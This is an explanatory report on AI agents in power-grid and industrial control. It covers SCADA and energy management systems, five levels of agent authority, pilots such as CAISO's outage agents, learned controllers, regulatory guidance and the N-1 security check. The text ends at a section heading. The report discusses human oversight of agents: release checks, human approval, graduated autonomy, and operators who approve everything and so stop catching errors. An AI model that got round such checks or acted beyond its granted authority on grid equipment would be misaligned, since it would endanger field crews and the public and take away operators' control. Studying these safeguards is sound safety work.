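# AI Agents in Grid and Industrial Control: How Far Existing Operational Safety Rules Reach

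## How operators control the grid and industrial plant today

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the breakers of a power grid, the valves of a refinery or the pumps of a waterworks. A mistake in OT can cut power to a town, overflow a tank or kill a line worker. The companies that run this equipment therefore follow strict operating rules, which engineers wrote for trained people and conventional automation. Neither category covers AI agents, which are software built on a language model or another learned model that plans steps and acts through tools. Since about 2024, laboratories and utilities have been trying such agents in and around control rooms. Whether the existing rules still protect people and equipment when an agent proposes or issues a command depends on what engineers assumed about the controller when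 they wrote each rule, so this section describes how control works without an agent.

### From the screen to the breaker and back

An electricity grid has two layers. The transmission network carries power in bulk over long distances, at high voltage to reduce losses. In Europe, that voltage is 100 to 400 kilovolts, according to *Power System Control Centers and EMS application* (Babazadeh, 2015). The distribution network carries the power from there to homes and businesses.

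Suppose a transmission line needs maintenance, and an operator in a control centre wants to open the circuit breaker at one end. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt the current of a loaded line, or even of a short circuit. The operator's screen, called a human-machine interface, shows the substation as a diagram with a symbol for each breaker. The operator selects the symbol for that breaker and orders the breaker to open. This order is a control command, an instruction that changes physical equipment.

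The operator's screen is part of the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers measurements from scattered sites into one control centre and sends commands back to them. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual path of a command. A control server in the control centre sends the command to the substation over a cable, radio, telephone or satellite link. There, a remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer wired to the equipment, turns the command into an electrical signal that releases the breaker's mechanism and separates its contacts.

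The measurement travels the same route in reverse. The RTU registers that the breaker has changed position and that the current has fallen to zero, the control server collects and logs both changes, and the symbol on the screen changes. An operator 200 kilometres away has no other evidence that the command worked. If a sensor sticks or a link drops out, the screen can keep showing an outdated state of the grid. NIST describes a scenario in which a microwave link fails and the control centre can no longer monitor part of its grid. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that also stops water treatment and pipelines.

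Industrial plants cover shorter distances than the grid and automate more of their control. To make a reactor hotter, an operator usually enters a new target temperature, called a setpoint, rather than moving a valve directly. In the control loop, a sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the setpoint and calculates a correction, an actuator (here a steam valve) moves, and the sensor measures again. The controller for a single machine or production line is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a ruggedised computer with a short, fixed program. Larger plants use a distributed control system (DCS), which coordinates many loops. Loops are often nested, so that the temperature loop supplies the setpoint for a faster loop that regulates steam flow. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. In a power station, a DCS runs the station itself but has to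 exchange data with the grid's SCADA system to keep the station's output in step with demand.

### What the control room calculates

SCADA delivers raw readings, some of which are wrong or missing. A transmission control centre therefore processes them in an energy management system (EMS), which IEEE's *Transmission Operation* describes as the platform that combines monitoring, analysis and control. The most important output of the EMS is the state estimate, the control centre's best calculation of present voltages and power flows from these imperfect readings.

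The calculation needs a network model, a computer model of the grid that records which lines and transformers exist, how they connect and what their electrical properties are. For any assumed set of voltages, the model predicts what every meter ought to read. The state estimator then searches for the voltages whose predictions fit the actual readings best. The standard method is weighted least squares, which minimises

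J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where x stands for the unknown voltages (a magnitude and an angle at every junction of the grid), zᵢ for the reading of meter i, hᵢ(x) for the reading that the model predicts, and σᵢ for the typical error of that meter. Dividing by σᵢ² makes good meters count for more. Take two meters on the same flow, one reading 100 megawatts with a typical error of 1, the other reading 106 with a typical error of 2. The best estimate is 101.2 megawatts, much closer to the better meter.

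Because the grid obeys known physical laws, the readings constrain one another, so the estimator can check them and fill in missing values. ABB, a supplier of these systems, says its estimator identifies likely errors in the measurements, recorded switch positions and model parameters, and calculates flows and voltages even where there is no meter. However, an estimator can find an error only if the error contradicts other data, and its results may not match the real grid if the model omits something, such as a new substation.

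Real-time contingency analysis starts from the state estimate and simulates the sudden loss of grid elements, one at a time, to check whether the rest of the grid would stay within its limits. Engineers also use the network model to try out an action before anyone takes it. Many recent papers call such a model a digital twin. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) defines a digital twin as a digital representation of the network model and real-time measurements that can simulate scenarios.

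Control rooms sometimes lose these tools. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, collects reports of such failures. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 220 events in three years, 103 of them losses of the state estimator or contingency analysis. The median outage lasted about an hour. None led to the loss of a generator, a transmission line or a customer's supply. The yearly number fell from 88 to 58, though a narrower reporting rule introduced in April 2019 probably accounts for part of the drop. The figures are old, but they show that trained staff can run a grid for an hour without these tools. NERC also urges companies to keep the network model current and to warn their neighbours before they add or remove a substation.

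### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort OT equipment by its distance from the physical process. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use the model in the guidance on AI in OT that they issued jointly with seven partner agencies, and describe the model as still widely accepted.

| Level | What belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices that sense or change the process | Circuit breaker |
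| 1 | Local controllers | Remote terminal unit |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Operator's screen |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Historian, a database of past measurements |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Server for accounts and work orders |

The command to open the breaker started at level 2, passed through level 1 and took effect at level 0. The model fits a factory better than a grid, whose control centre supervises hundreds of sites, but in both, a faulty message causes physical movement more directly at lower levels.

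### Who gives the orders

Transmission operators run the high-voltage grid. The term covers both the organisation and its staff on shift. A reliability coordinator watches a wider area, usually with several transmission operators in it, and can order them to act when trouble in one network threatens another. A distribution controller runs the lower-voltage network of a town or region, often with far fewer measurements, and spends much of the day talking to field crews. A plant operator does the corresponding job in a factory, refinery or power station. Field crews work at the equipment itself, where they operate switches that have no remote control, check by eye that a line is open at both ends, and connect it to earth before they touch it. They are also the people most exposed to others' errors, since a controller who closes the wrong breaker can put full voltage on a line that a crew is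 repairing.

Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, a report on a language-model assistant for control rooms, note that North American transmission operators pass a NERC examination, train at length on their own network and make decisions in consultation with colleagues. The NERC standards they work under ran to 1,926 pages, and regional and company procedures bring the total to several thousand. Operators have to find the right page quickly, sometimes in an emergency, which is one reason utilities are interested in language models.

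Issuing the command is a small part of an operator's job. In the decision flow in *Digital Twin + AI*, the operator starts with a measurement and works out what it means, whether it is normal, why it is happening and what will follow if it persists. The operator then compares possible remedies, often by simulation, before acting and verifying the result.

### Automation that acts without approval

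Much of the grid already runs without a person approving each action. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and trips the breaker when the readings match a fault, typically within a tenth of a second. It follows its own local program, with no instruction from the control centre. Control loops in industrial plants also adjust valves all day without anyone approving each change.

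Automatic generation control works on a larger scale. Every few seconds it adjusts the output of generators at several power stations to hold the grid's frequency and the agreed exchanges with neighbouring areas. Leaving aside a small correction for meter errors, it works from one sum:

area control error = (actual export − scheduled export) + B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Suppose an area should export 500 megawatts but exports 480, and the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60. If B is 500 megawatts per hertz, the error is −20 − 10 = −30 megawatts, and the program raises generation by about 30 megawatts.

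Companies need such devices because, as NIST observes, people may be unable to meet the timing requirements reliably. They trust a relay because it has one narrow task, reads a handful of inputs and follows fixed logic. A technician can inject a test current, check that the relay trips at the set value and after the set delay, and expect the same result next year. A relay with a bad setting will trip a healthy line, but it will do so whenever the same conditions return, so investigators can reproduce the error and correct it.

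According to NIST, simple controllers with preset algorithms handle many control functions well, while more complex systems need human operators to make sure that each action suits the larger objective. Until recently, little software could attempt the operators' work.

### What an AI agent changes

Existing control systems already use some forms of AI, so the term alone does not distinguish them from AI agents. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, points out that the energy industry has used AI for decades, beginning with expert systems that imitated a specialist's judgement through if-then rules. CISA and ASD's ACSC count ladder logic, the diagram-like language in which engineers program many PLCs, as AI without machine learning. Some modern PLCs also run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies. These models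 learn their behaviour from data, but each has one task and one kind of output, and engineers can measure its error rate on recorded cases.

A relay reads currents and voltages, but an agent's inputs are open-ended. They may include alarms, shift notes, maintenance records, weather forecasts and procedures, much of it in free text, and no test bench can run through every combination.

The agent's outputs also vary. CISA and ASD's ACSC explain that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Developers can reduce or remove that randomness, and probably should for control work. The agent would still be less predictable than a relay, because it may propose different remedies when two colleagues describe the same fault in different words.

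The agent also chooses its own steps. When a line is overloaded, a conventional scheme might cut the output of one named generator by a set amount if the flow stays above a limit for ten seconds. An agent with the same alarm could look up the line's rating, search the operators' log for a similar case, simulate a few remedies on the network model and then recommend lowering one generator's output, raising another's or switching a different line. On another day it might skip the log, or stop after the first simulation that looks good enough. An engineer can review the conventional scheme once and approve it for years, but approving the agent's software does not settle which actions it will take.

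CISA and ASD's ACSC say that companies almost certainly should not use language models to make safety decisions in OT, because the models can produce plausible but false information.

An AI agent resembles a human operator more than a relay in that it reads free text, varies in its answers and chooses its own steps. The grid has depended on human operators for a century, but the industry manages their variability through examinations, supervised training and personal responsibility, which do not transfer easily to software. In the eGridGPT design, Choi and colleagues keep a person in the final decision partly because the assistant is not legally accountable. An agent has neither a relay's test record nor an operator's licence, so much depends on the rules that surround it.

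Five of those rules matter most. The N-1 check tests whether the grid would stay within its operating limits if it suddenly lost any single listed element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Under operator authorization, a qualified person with the proper authority must approve a command. A switching order is a written, checked sequence of steps for a job such as isolating a line, and the people carrying it out confirm each step before starting the next. Protection systems, which include relays on the grid and safety instrumented systems in plants, disconnect equipment or bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, regardless of who or what sent the last command. Under IEC 62443, an international series of security standards for industrial control systems, companies divide their equipment into zones with common security requirements and control the communication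 paths, or conduits, between them.

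## How much authority pilots and official guidance give AI agents

How much those five rules must do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that looks up procedures can mislead an operator, and one with access to the control server can also open a breaker. An agent's authority level is how far it may go without a person. The systems that utilities, plants and laboratories have described so far can be sorted into five levels.

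### The five levels and their blurred edges

| Level | What the agent may do | Grid example | Plant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer | Find or explain information | List the planned outages that affect a given line | Find the restart procedure for a pump |
| 2. Recommend | Propose an action, which a person then carries out | Suggest lowering one generator's output to relieve an overloaded line | Suggest a reactor temperature two degrees lower |
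| 3. Prepare | Fill in a complete command, which a person releases | Select a breaker and queue the order to open it | Enter a new setpoint and wait for the operator to confirm it |
| 4. Act within preset limits | Issue commands inside boundaries that people fixed beforehand | Adjust the voltage settings of solar farms within a band | Move a steam valve between 30% and 60% open |
| 5. Act unsupervised | Choose and issue any command that its access permits | Re-route power around storm damage | Restart a unit after a shutdown |

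The levels rank how much an agent is permitted to do, which does not always match how dangerous it is. A level 4 controller that trims one valve may be safer than a level 1 chatbot that gives a field crew the wrong earthing procedure. The boundaries between levels are also unclear in practice, even at the lowest levels. If an operator asks which procedures apply and the agent returns only one, it is in effect recommending that procedure. An agent that marks 12 of 500 maintenance requests as unusual also steers the reviewer's attention away from the other 488.

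Levels 2 and 3 differ in who turns a decision into a command. At level 2, an operator who reads a suggestion to open a breaker has to find the breaker on the substation diagram and select it, and may notice while doing so that a crew is working on the line. At level 3, the agent has already selected the breaker and the operator only has to click once. That saves time in an emergency, but the operator no longer has a reason to look at the diagram.

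Levels 3 and 4 differ in who releases the command. Many designs put a release check between the agent and the equipment. This is a program outside the agent that decides whether a proposed command goes through. If it forwards every command that passes its tests, no person approves the individual command, and the agent works at level 4 however strict the tests are. Level 4 becomes level 5 when the limits no longer rule out any action that matters. A limit that keeps all voltages within 5% of normal still lets the agent switch off any line whose loss keeps voltages in that band, including a line that the grid needs in reserve.

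A harder case is the recommendation that operators accept every time. On paper it is still advice, since they could refuse it. Whether it works as advice depends on what happens to the bad recommendations. If an agent makes N recommendations a day, a share e of them are wrong, and operators catch a share c of the wrong ones, then

wrong actions per day = N × e × (1 − c)

If an agent makes 200 recommendations a day and 2% are wrong, operators receive four bad ones daily. Operators who catch three of them let one through, but if they approve everything, level 2 stops no more errors than level 5, where the agent acts alone.

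A company cannot tell from the acceptance rate how often operators would catch a wrong recommendation. Operators who accept 98% of the advice may have rejected the bad 2%, or they may have rejected good advice and accepted the bad. To find out, the company has to insert known errors into training sessions or check afterwards which accepted actions were wrong. Advice that operators always accept still counts as advice if they would have caught a wrong recommendation.

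### Pilots that read and advise

The best-documented agent project at a grid operator concerns maintenance requests. Owners must submit a request to the reliability coordinator before taking a line or generator out of service for work, because outages that are harmless separately can together leave the grid short of capacity. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment a day. About 3,000 outages are active at any time, and analysts spend around 40 hours reviewing each day of outages.

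These figures come from Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026), which describes what CAISO and others presented at an engineering conference. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the company that built the agents, so the public gets CAISO's results from its supplier. The pilot dates from July 2025, when Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) announced that AI had "breached the control room doors". The agents were in production by the 2026 conference.

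One agent checks the next day's requests overnight, compares them with past outages, looks for modelling problems and market effects, and flags anomalies. A second answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third watches critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. OATI also lists "autonomous agents", meaning agents triggered by an event instead of a person's request, but these too analyse, monitor and advise. None of the agents Khuhro describes changes equipment, and CAISO's reviewers keep the final decision. The project therefore belongs at levels 1 and 2, and most of its work happens a day before the control room needs the result.

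CAISO reports that the agents process more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, or about a second each. Forty hours of analyst time for 700 requests is roughly three and a half minutes each. This comparison overstates the time saved, because analysts still review the requests in the morning. Khuhro does not say how many analyst hours remain or what share of problem requests the agents miss. When an audience member asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the agents with classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. But people can catch a missed problem only if they also examine requests that the agents did not flag, which uses up some of the time saved.

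Alarm handling comes closer to real-time control. In a large disturbance, a control room may receive 1,000 alarms an hour. NLR has built an alarm tool called SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool) as part of its eGridGPT assistant. It reads the alarm database and the operating instructions, calls simulation tools and summarizes the alarms in a few sentences. In NLR's example, the tool prompts the operator with three yes-or-no questions: whether it should restart the communication link because measurements have stopped arriving from several substations, whether it should rerun the power-flow calculation because lines are overloading, and whether it should redispatch the generators under automatic control because frequency is falling.

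The three questions look alike on a screen, but only the third would change the output of power stations. If the operator's "yes" triggers the change directly, the tool works at level 3. If the operator still has to enter the change, it works at level 2. NLR doesn't say which applies in its example. NLR also wants eGridGPT to study 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes, which would save engineers much manual work. Neither this figure nor the alarm rate measures how often the advice is right.

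The US Department of Energy funds SEA-IT, which runs on a local model, according to *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026). Earlier slides from NREL, now called NLR, describe the automated study process as a proof of concept. Both are research systems, as far as the laboratory's presentations show, but NLR names a "fully automated" combination of eGridGPT and the network model as the next step. Its list of functions for future control rooms also includes automation "especially in emergency condition".

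ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sometimes appears in lists of agent adopters, with less reason. In December 2025 its technology and security committee heard a talk on PowerAgent, a Harvard research project in which agents operate the simulation programs that engineers already use. Xie (2025) showed in *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* how such agents could study the connection of a data centre. Guided by an engineer, they check for congested lines, voltage problems and N-1 violations, then suggest remedies. This is level 2 work on a simulator. ERCOT's interest is understandable, since it was tracking 189 gigawatts of proposed large loads, up from 56 in September 2024. Its own white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), takes a more modest position, presenting machine learning as decision support that provides forecasts and recommendations to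 operators who have to respond quickly.

Other projects fall at the same levels. EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, built a prototype called aLLarMa that lets staff question alarm records in ordinary language, which is a clear case of level 1. EPRI's *Real Time Operations* lists plans to try it on real data in 2025. In Europe, Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs the studies in a distribution company's management software and briefs the operator on the results. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes something similar for a transmission operator, with language models that call simulation tools in structured workflows under human supervision. It is a position paper, so it shows what engineers intend but offers no operating record.

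### Learned controllers that issue commands

The clearest published cases of AI issuing control commands involve narrow learned controllers rather than language models. For the grid, Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a 2026 laboratory test of a controller that sends coordinated setpoints to inverters, the devices that feed power from solar panels and batteries into the grid and can help hold its voltage. Researchers connected the controller to commercial inverters while a simulator produced rapidly changing grid conditions, and measured how fast the controller responded.

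The controller worked at level 4 because no person approved each new setpoint, but no customer depended on the result. The team added real hardware because pure simulation can miss communication problems, and it treats the tests as a check before field use. The experiment provides evidence about response speed in the laboratory, but it cannot show how the controller would behave beside a utility's other equipment, with meters that fail and crews who change the network.

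Learned control has run a real industrial plant for years. Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, developed a controller based on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a score for the outcome. The chemical company ENEOS Materials used it on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Operators had previously controlled the column by hand. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the two companies had agreed to adopt the controller officially after almost a year of successful operation. The companies called this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant.

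The controller reads the state of the column and adjusts it without anyone approving each change, which puts it at level 4. Yokogawa reported that it used 40% less steam and caused 40% less carbon dioxide than manual control, while the product still met its standards. Those figures compare the controller with people turning valves by judgement, not with a well-tuned conventional controller. They also come from the supplier and its customer, though the customer is affected by the result and kept the system. *"A world's first" is now routine*, published by Yokogawa, describes the controller as still in use at the plant in Yokkaichi, and the column was still the case study in Yokogawa's *From Automation to Autonomy AI Driven Process Control* (2026).

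The ENEOS controller runs one column with a fixed set of measurements and actions, so this case does not prove that an AI agent can run a refinery. The controller does not read shift notes, and it cannot consult a manual or restart a pump elsewhere. In these respects it is more like a relay than a language-model agent, and engineers can test it as they would a relay. The case does show that a company will grant level 4 to a learned system when the task is narrow and the results can be measured over many months.

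### What utilities report and what vendors promise

Utilities say they use AI mostly for forecasts and inspections. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, lists customer service, mapping and the early detection of equipment problems. The New York Power Authority analyses drone images to find trees near its lines, and National Grid uses AI to look for spare capacity for large new customers. None of these systems issues a control command. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a market-research summary, finds fast adoption across the industry in forecasting and planning, but little in real-time autonomous control.

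Suppliers expect agents to do more in the near future. In slides for grid companies, Amazon Web Services (2026) presents agents as the point where AI "moves from answering to acting", and its list of uses includes an agent that dispatches field crews and a "grid control room co-operator". OATI told Latitude Media, in *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, that it eventually expects to have hundreds of agents available on its platform. These are forecasts from companies selling the technology, but they may still come true. CAISO's project went from launch to production in about a year, which is fast for this industry, but at their present level of authority its agents can make a mistake without causing any equipment to operate.

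On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water companies to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with their AI policies and procedures. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, quotes the commission's concern about fabricated output, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The companies must also report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). National Grid said it would provide the inventory.

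This audit requires the companies to make disclosures but does not prohibit any use of AI. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. That definition covers both a demand forecast and an agent that switches lines, although they pose different kinds of risk. Knowing the type of model would not separate these risks either, because a generative model may write customer emails while a classical one adjusts voltages. The commission would learn much more about the danger to the grid from an inventory that recorded each system's level of authority and who can raise it.

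*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports an expert's view that most utilities could not trace afterwards which data an AI system had used, which actions it took and why. This is one person's judgement, but if it is roughly right, many companies could not investigate an agent's mistake the way engineers investigate a relay's.

### What the official guidance permits

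A November 2024 NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations took the position that the operator has the final input. Read literally, this allows levels 1 to 3 and rules out the rest, though a white paper imposes no duties. NERC's reliability standards do bind North American grid companies, but its newest AI-related proposals concern the electricity AI consumes rather than its use in grid operations. They would apply to data centres and other computing loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above, and in October 2026 they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, according to Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026).

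The joint principles for AI in OT, issued in December 2025, address control directly. Nine agencies from seven countries stand behind them, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its German and Dutch counterparts. The principles cover machine learning, language models and AI agents in the OT of critical infrastructure. They are voluntary, and on control they recommend that companies

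- limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response
- build in points where a person can intervene, wherever AI changes control logic
- define thresholds at which the process returns to conventional automation or manual control
- log the AI's decisions under an identity of its own, distinct from those of users and other machines.

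CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting AI control of equipment but don't prohibit it, and they set no numerical limit or list of permitted actions. They warn that when AI is in control, problems can escalate before operators notice. A controller like the one at ENEOS could satisfy the principles if the company can detect its failures and run the column without it. The agencies are stricter about language models, advising against their use for safety decisions. They mean physical safety, so the advice covers any command that could injure someone, including much of the switching on a grid where crews are working.

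The same document places language models mainly on business networks, at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, perhaps working on data exported from OT. It places predictive models that classify or forecast closer to the equipment. The agencies also tell companies to ask whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. This is sensible advice, but pilots rarely seem to report following it.

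In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) followed with guidance on AI agents in general. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC) recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. It is also voluntary. The agencies wrote it for IT environments, though they name critical infrastructure among the intended readers. For governance in OT, they refer to the December principles.

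The restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, taken literally, would exclude every control command of any consequence. It might even exclude CAISO's agents, which read sensitive operational data but do not change anything. Yet the same guidance recommends human approval for an agent's high-stakes actions and approval by several agents for moderate ones, which would be unnecessary if agents had only low-risk tasks. The most likely explanation is that the agencies expect companies to give agents riskier tasks despite the recommendation and want safeguards in place when they do. They favour graduated autonomy, in which a company extends an agent's access step by step as evidence accumulates and withdraws it after failures. They also want agents to stop and call a person when uncertain, and mechanisms to prevent an agent with a low-risk task from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

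None of these texts would prevent a utility from giving an agent control of a substation. Binding limits have to come from other sources, such as NERC's certification rules for operators, its critical infrastructure protection standards for cybersecurity and, in Europe, the EU AI Act. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. One part of the US government is thus financing systems whose authority another part wants to limit, though the two positions are compatible as long as the tools stay advisory.

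### The arguments for more authority

The first argument for giving agents more authority is speed. Large spinning generators resist sudden changes in frequency because of their weight. Solar panels and batteries connect through inverters and mostly lack that inertia, so frequency changes faster as they replace conventional power stations. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) argues that frequency already changes faster than automatic generation control can respond. If that is right, a person could not approve control actions in time. Shamseldein proposes a learned controller with a two-stage safety system around it.

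But this argument mainly supports small controllers with a narrow task, such as those of Shamseldein and Sandia, which engineers can test much as they test other automation. It gives little reason to let a general-purpose agent open breakers. A large language model that reads alarms, consults a manual and runs a simulation is also too slow to catch a frequency drop within seconds, and the December principles cite delay as a reason to limit AI control.

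For decisions that take minutes, the case for AI rests on operator overload. CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, set up a working group on AI in control rooms partly because operators face too much data and a growing mental load. Eurelectric describes operators who have to start and interpret studies by hand in several separate programs. When 1,000 alarms arrive in an hour, nobody reads them all. A tool that finds the four that matter would be valuable even without authority to act, and most of the time it saves is reading time. Moving from level 2 to level 3 saves only the seconds an operator needs to enter the command. Those seconds may matter in an emergency, but they also give the operator time to glance at the diagram, which may matter too.

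Staffing is the better argument for higher levels. Khuhro notes that operators now manage more data and faster change, often with less experience than their predecessors. A utility that cannot find enough qualified people must either give operators less time to review each of the agent's proposals or let some through without approval. By the formula above, a tired operator with a low c already provides little protection, so openly operating at level 4 with firm limits could be safer than operating at level 2 in name only. This seems to be the strongest reason to take level 4 seriously for routine tasks, although it depends on limits that exclude the dangerous actions.

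### The arguments for caution

Much of the evidence for caution comes from people who build these systems. Xie told the ERCOT committee that language-model agents tend to make mistakes when they carry out complex tasks from start to finish. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that language models generate data categories that do not exist in the grid model and sometimes fail to follow instructions, for example by returning a query in the wrong language. To address this, the laboratory gives the models structured data, has them call conventional solvers, and repeats the contingency analysis on any action they recommend. This should catch many calculation errors, but it will not help if the data are stale, which the laboratory warns can lead to invalid answers and possibly to cascading failures.

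Models have been improving quickly, so mistakes of this kind may soon be rare. Unfamiliar situations are harder to fix. Operators most need help in emergencies, according to NLR, and these are also where past data are scarcest. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, against a typical winter peak of 57 and an assumed extreme of 67. Choi lists such cases, on which nobody has trained a model, among the obstacles to adoption, along with confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training sets. An agent may handle ordinary requests well for months before it faces its first emergency. Utilities drill human operators on simulators for the same reason, and an agent could go through the same drills. Passing them would be better evidence that it can handle an emergency than a good record on routine work.

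The December principles warn that staff who rely on AI agents may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. This complicates graduated autonomy, because each step that hands routine work to an agent gives less practice to the supervisors who must judge whether the next step is safe. Companies can counter this by having staff work without the agent at regular intervals, though doing so gives up some of the savings.

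For language-model agents, the pilots so far justify levels 1 and 2 but offer little evidence for going higher, because their published results measure speed and workload. An agent that processes 500 requests in eight minutes can still miss an important one. CAISO is well placed to fill this gap because its reviewers already decide on the requests that the agents have analysed. If it published how often reviewers overruled a flag and how often an unflagged request later caused trouble, utilities could estimate e and c from real work instead of guessing.

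## The N-1 check applied to an agent's commands

A control room can test an agent's command the way it tests an operator's, by simulating it on the network model before it reaches the breaker. On a transmission grid, the simulation has to show whether the grid would still be N-1 secure afterwards. This check is decades older than AI agents, is based on physics and gives a yes-or-no answer, so it suits the decision to release a command or block it. It works well for a single command, but less well when several arrive together or in quick succession.

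### Within limits now, and after the next loss

The three kinds of operating limits are equipment ratings, upper and lower voltage limits, and stability limits, which cap how much power a part of the grid can carry before its generators fall out of step or its voltage collapses. North American rules have used this definition since April 2024, according to ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation from one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance with NERC's standards.

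N-1 security is a stricter condition than a grid being within its limits at this moment. Under the European Union's 2017 regulation on transmission system operation, the elements still running after a contingency must be able to handle the new situation without breaching a limit. N stands for the elements in service, and 1 for the one that has just failed.

Under the regulation, the grid is in the normal state if it is within its limits and would remain so after any contingency on the operator's list, once available countermeasures have taken effect. It is in the alert state if it is still within its limits but at least one listed contingency would breach them even after countermeasures. The grid can look healthy on an operator's screen in this state, because no line is overloaded yet. It is in the emergency state if it already breaches a limit.

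North American rules make a similar distinction with two sets of ratings. A line can carry its normal rating continuously and its higher emergency rating for a limited time. Under NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, present flows must generally stay within normal ratings. After any single listed loss, flows must stay within emergency ratings and voltages within emergency limits. The loss must also not cause instability or a cascade, in which each failure overloads the next element.

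The result of an N-1 check depends on which contingencies are on the list. NERC requires the list to include at least the loss of any single generator, transmission circuit, transformer, shunt device (equipment that raises or lowers the local voltage) or pole of a direct-current link. Reliability coordinators can add combinations. In *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024) give the example of two lines on the same tower, and note that control rooms usually leave out equipment below about 100 kilovolts and generators below 50 megawatts. Even so, the list for a very large area such as the western United States can exceed 9,000 contingencies.

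### The calculation

The quickest version of the test needs one line of arithmetic for each pair of lines. If line k fails, the new flow on line l is approximately

f_l + LODF(l,k) × f_k

where f_l and f_k are the flows on the two lines before the failure. The size of the result, whatever its direction, must not exceed the emergency rating of line l. LODF stands for line outage distribution factor, the share of line k's former flow that moves to line l. A factor of 0.3 means that if line k was carrying 100 megawatts, 30 of them now flow over line l. The factor can also be negative, in which case the failure relieves line l or reverses its flow.

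Engineers calculate the factor from the network model. Suppose someone feeds 1 megawatt into the grid at one end of line k and takes it out at the other. A share p_k travels along line k itself, and a share p_l passes over line l. To imitate the loss of line k, the engineer chooses an imaginary transfer T between its ends that is exactly as large as the flow on the line, so that the rest of the grid gets nothing from it. That requires f_k + p_k × T = T, which gives T = f_k / (1 − p_k). The transfer adds p_l × T to line l, and therefore

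LODF(l,k) = p_l / (1 − p_k)

If four identical parallel lines are the only route, each line's share is 1/4 and the factor is (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3, so each surviving line picks up a third of what the lost line was carrying.

Experienced operators do a rough version of this in their heads. Anderson and colleagues describe a simulated grid with three lines between two substations, one out of service and the other two loaded to about 70% of their limit. An operator would reason that losing one more line would load the last to 140%. The contingency software calculates 134.8%, which implies that about 93% of the lost line's power shifts to the last line, presumably because the rest flows through other parts of the grid.

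The linear test ignores reactive power, the part of the current that sustains voltage without delivering energy, so it cannot detect voltage problems. A full power-flow calculation can, but it has to solve a set of nonlinear equations for every contingency. Both methods assume that the grid settles after a failure and calculate only its condition once it has. But the loss of a large generator can set off swings that disconnect other units before the grid settles. Contingency software also generally doesn't remove the equipment that would trip next, so it shows the first overload of a cascade but not the blackout. Control rooms use separate stability studies for these dangers, and the European regulation requires a stability assessment at least once a year, or more often if stability limits are close.

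Sometimes the full calculation finds no solution, either because of a modelling error or because the voltage would really collapse. Anderson and colleagues report that operators treat these contingencies as potential collapses and usually phone an engineer. A release check should likewise refuse the command when the calculation fails, because a failed calculation produces an empty list of violations, just as a safe command does.

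Researchers have proposed machine learning for contingency analysis since the 1970s. According to Anderson and colleagues, few if any of these tools have reached a control room, because the grid's layout keeps changing and so training data soon stop matching it. The N-1 check is therefore likely to remain a conventional calculation even if an AI agent proposes the command.

### The duties that make it a rule

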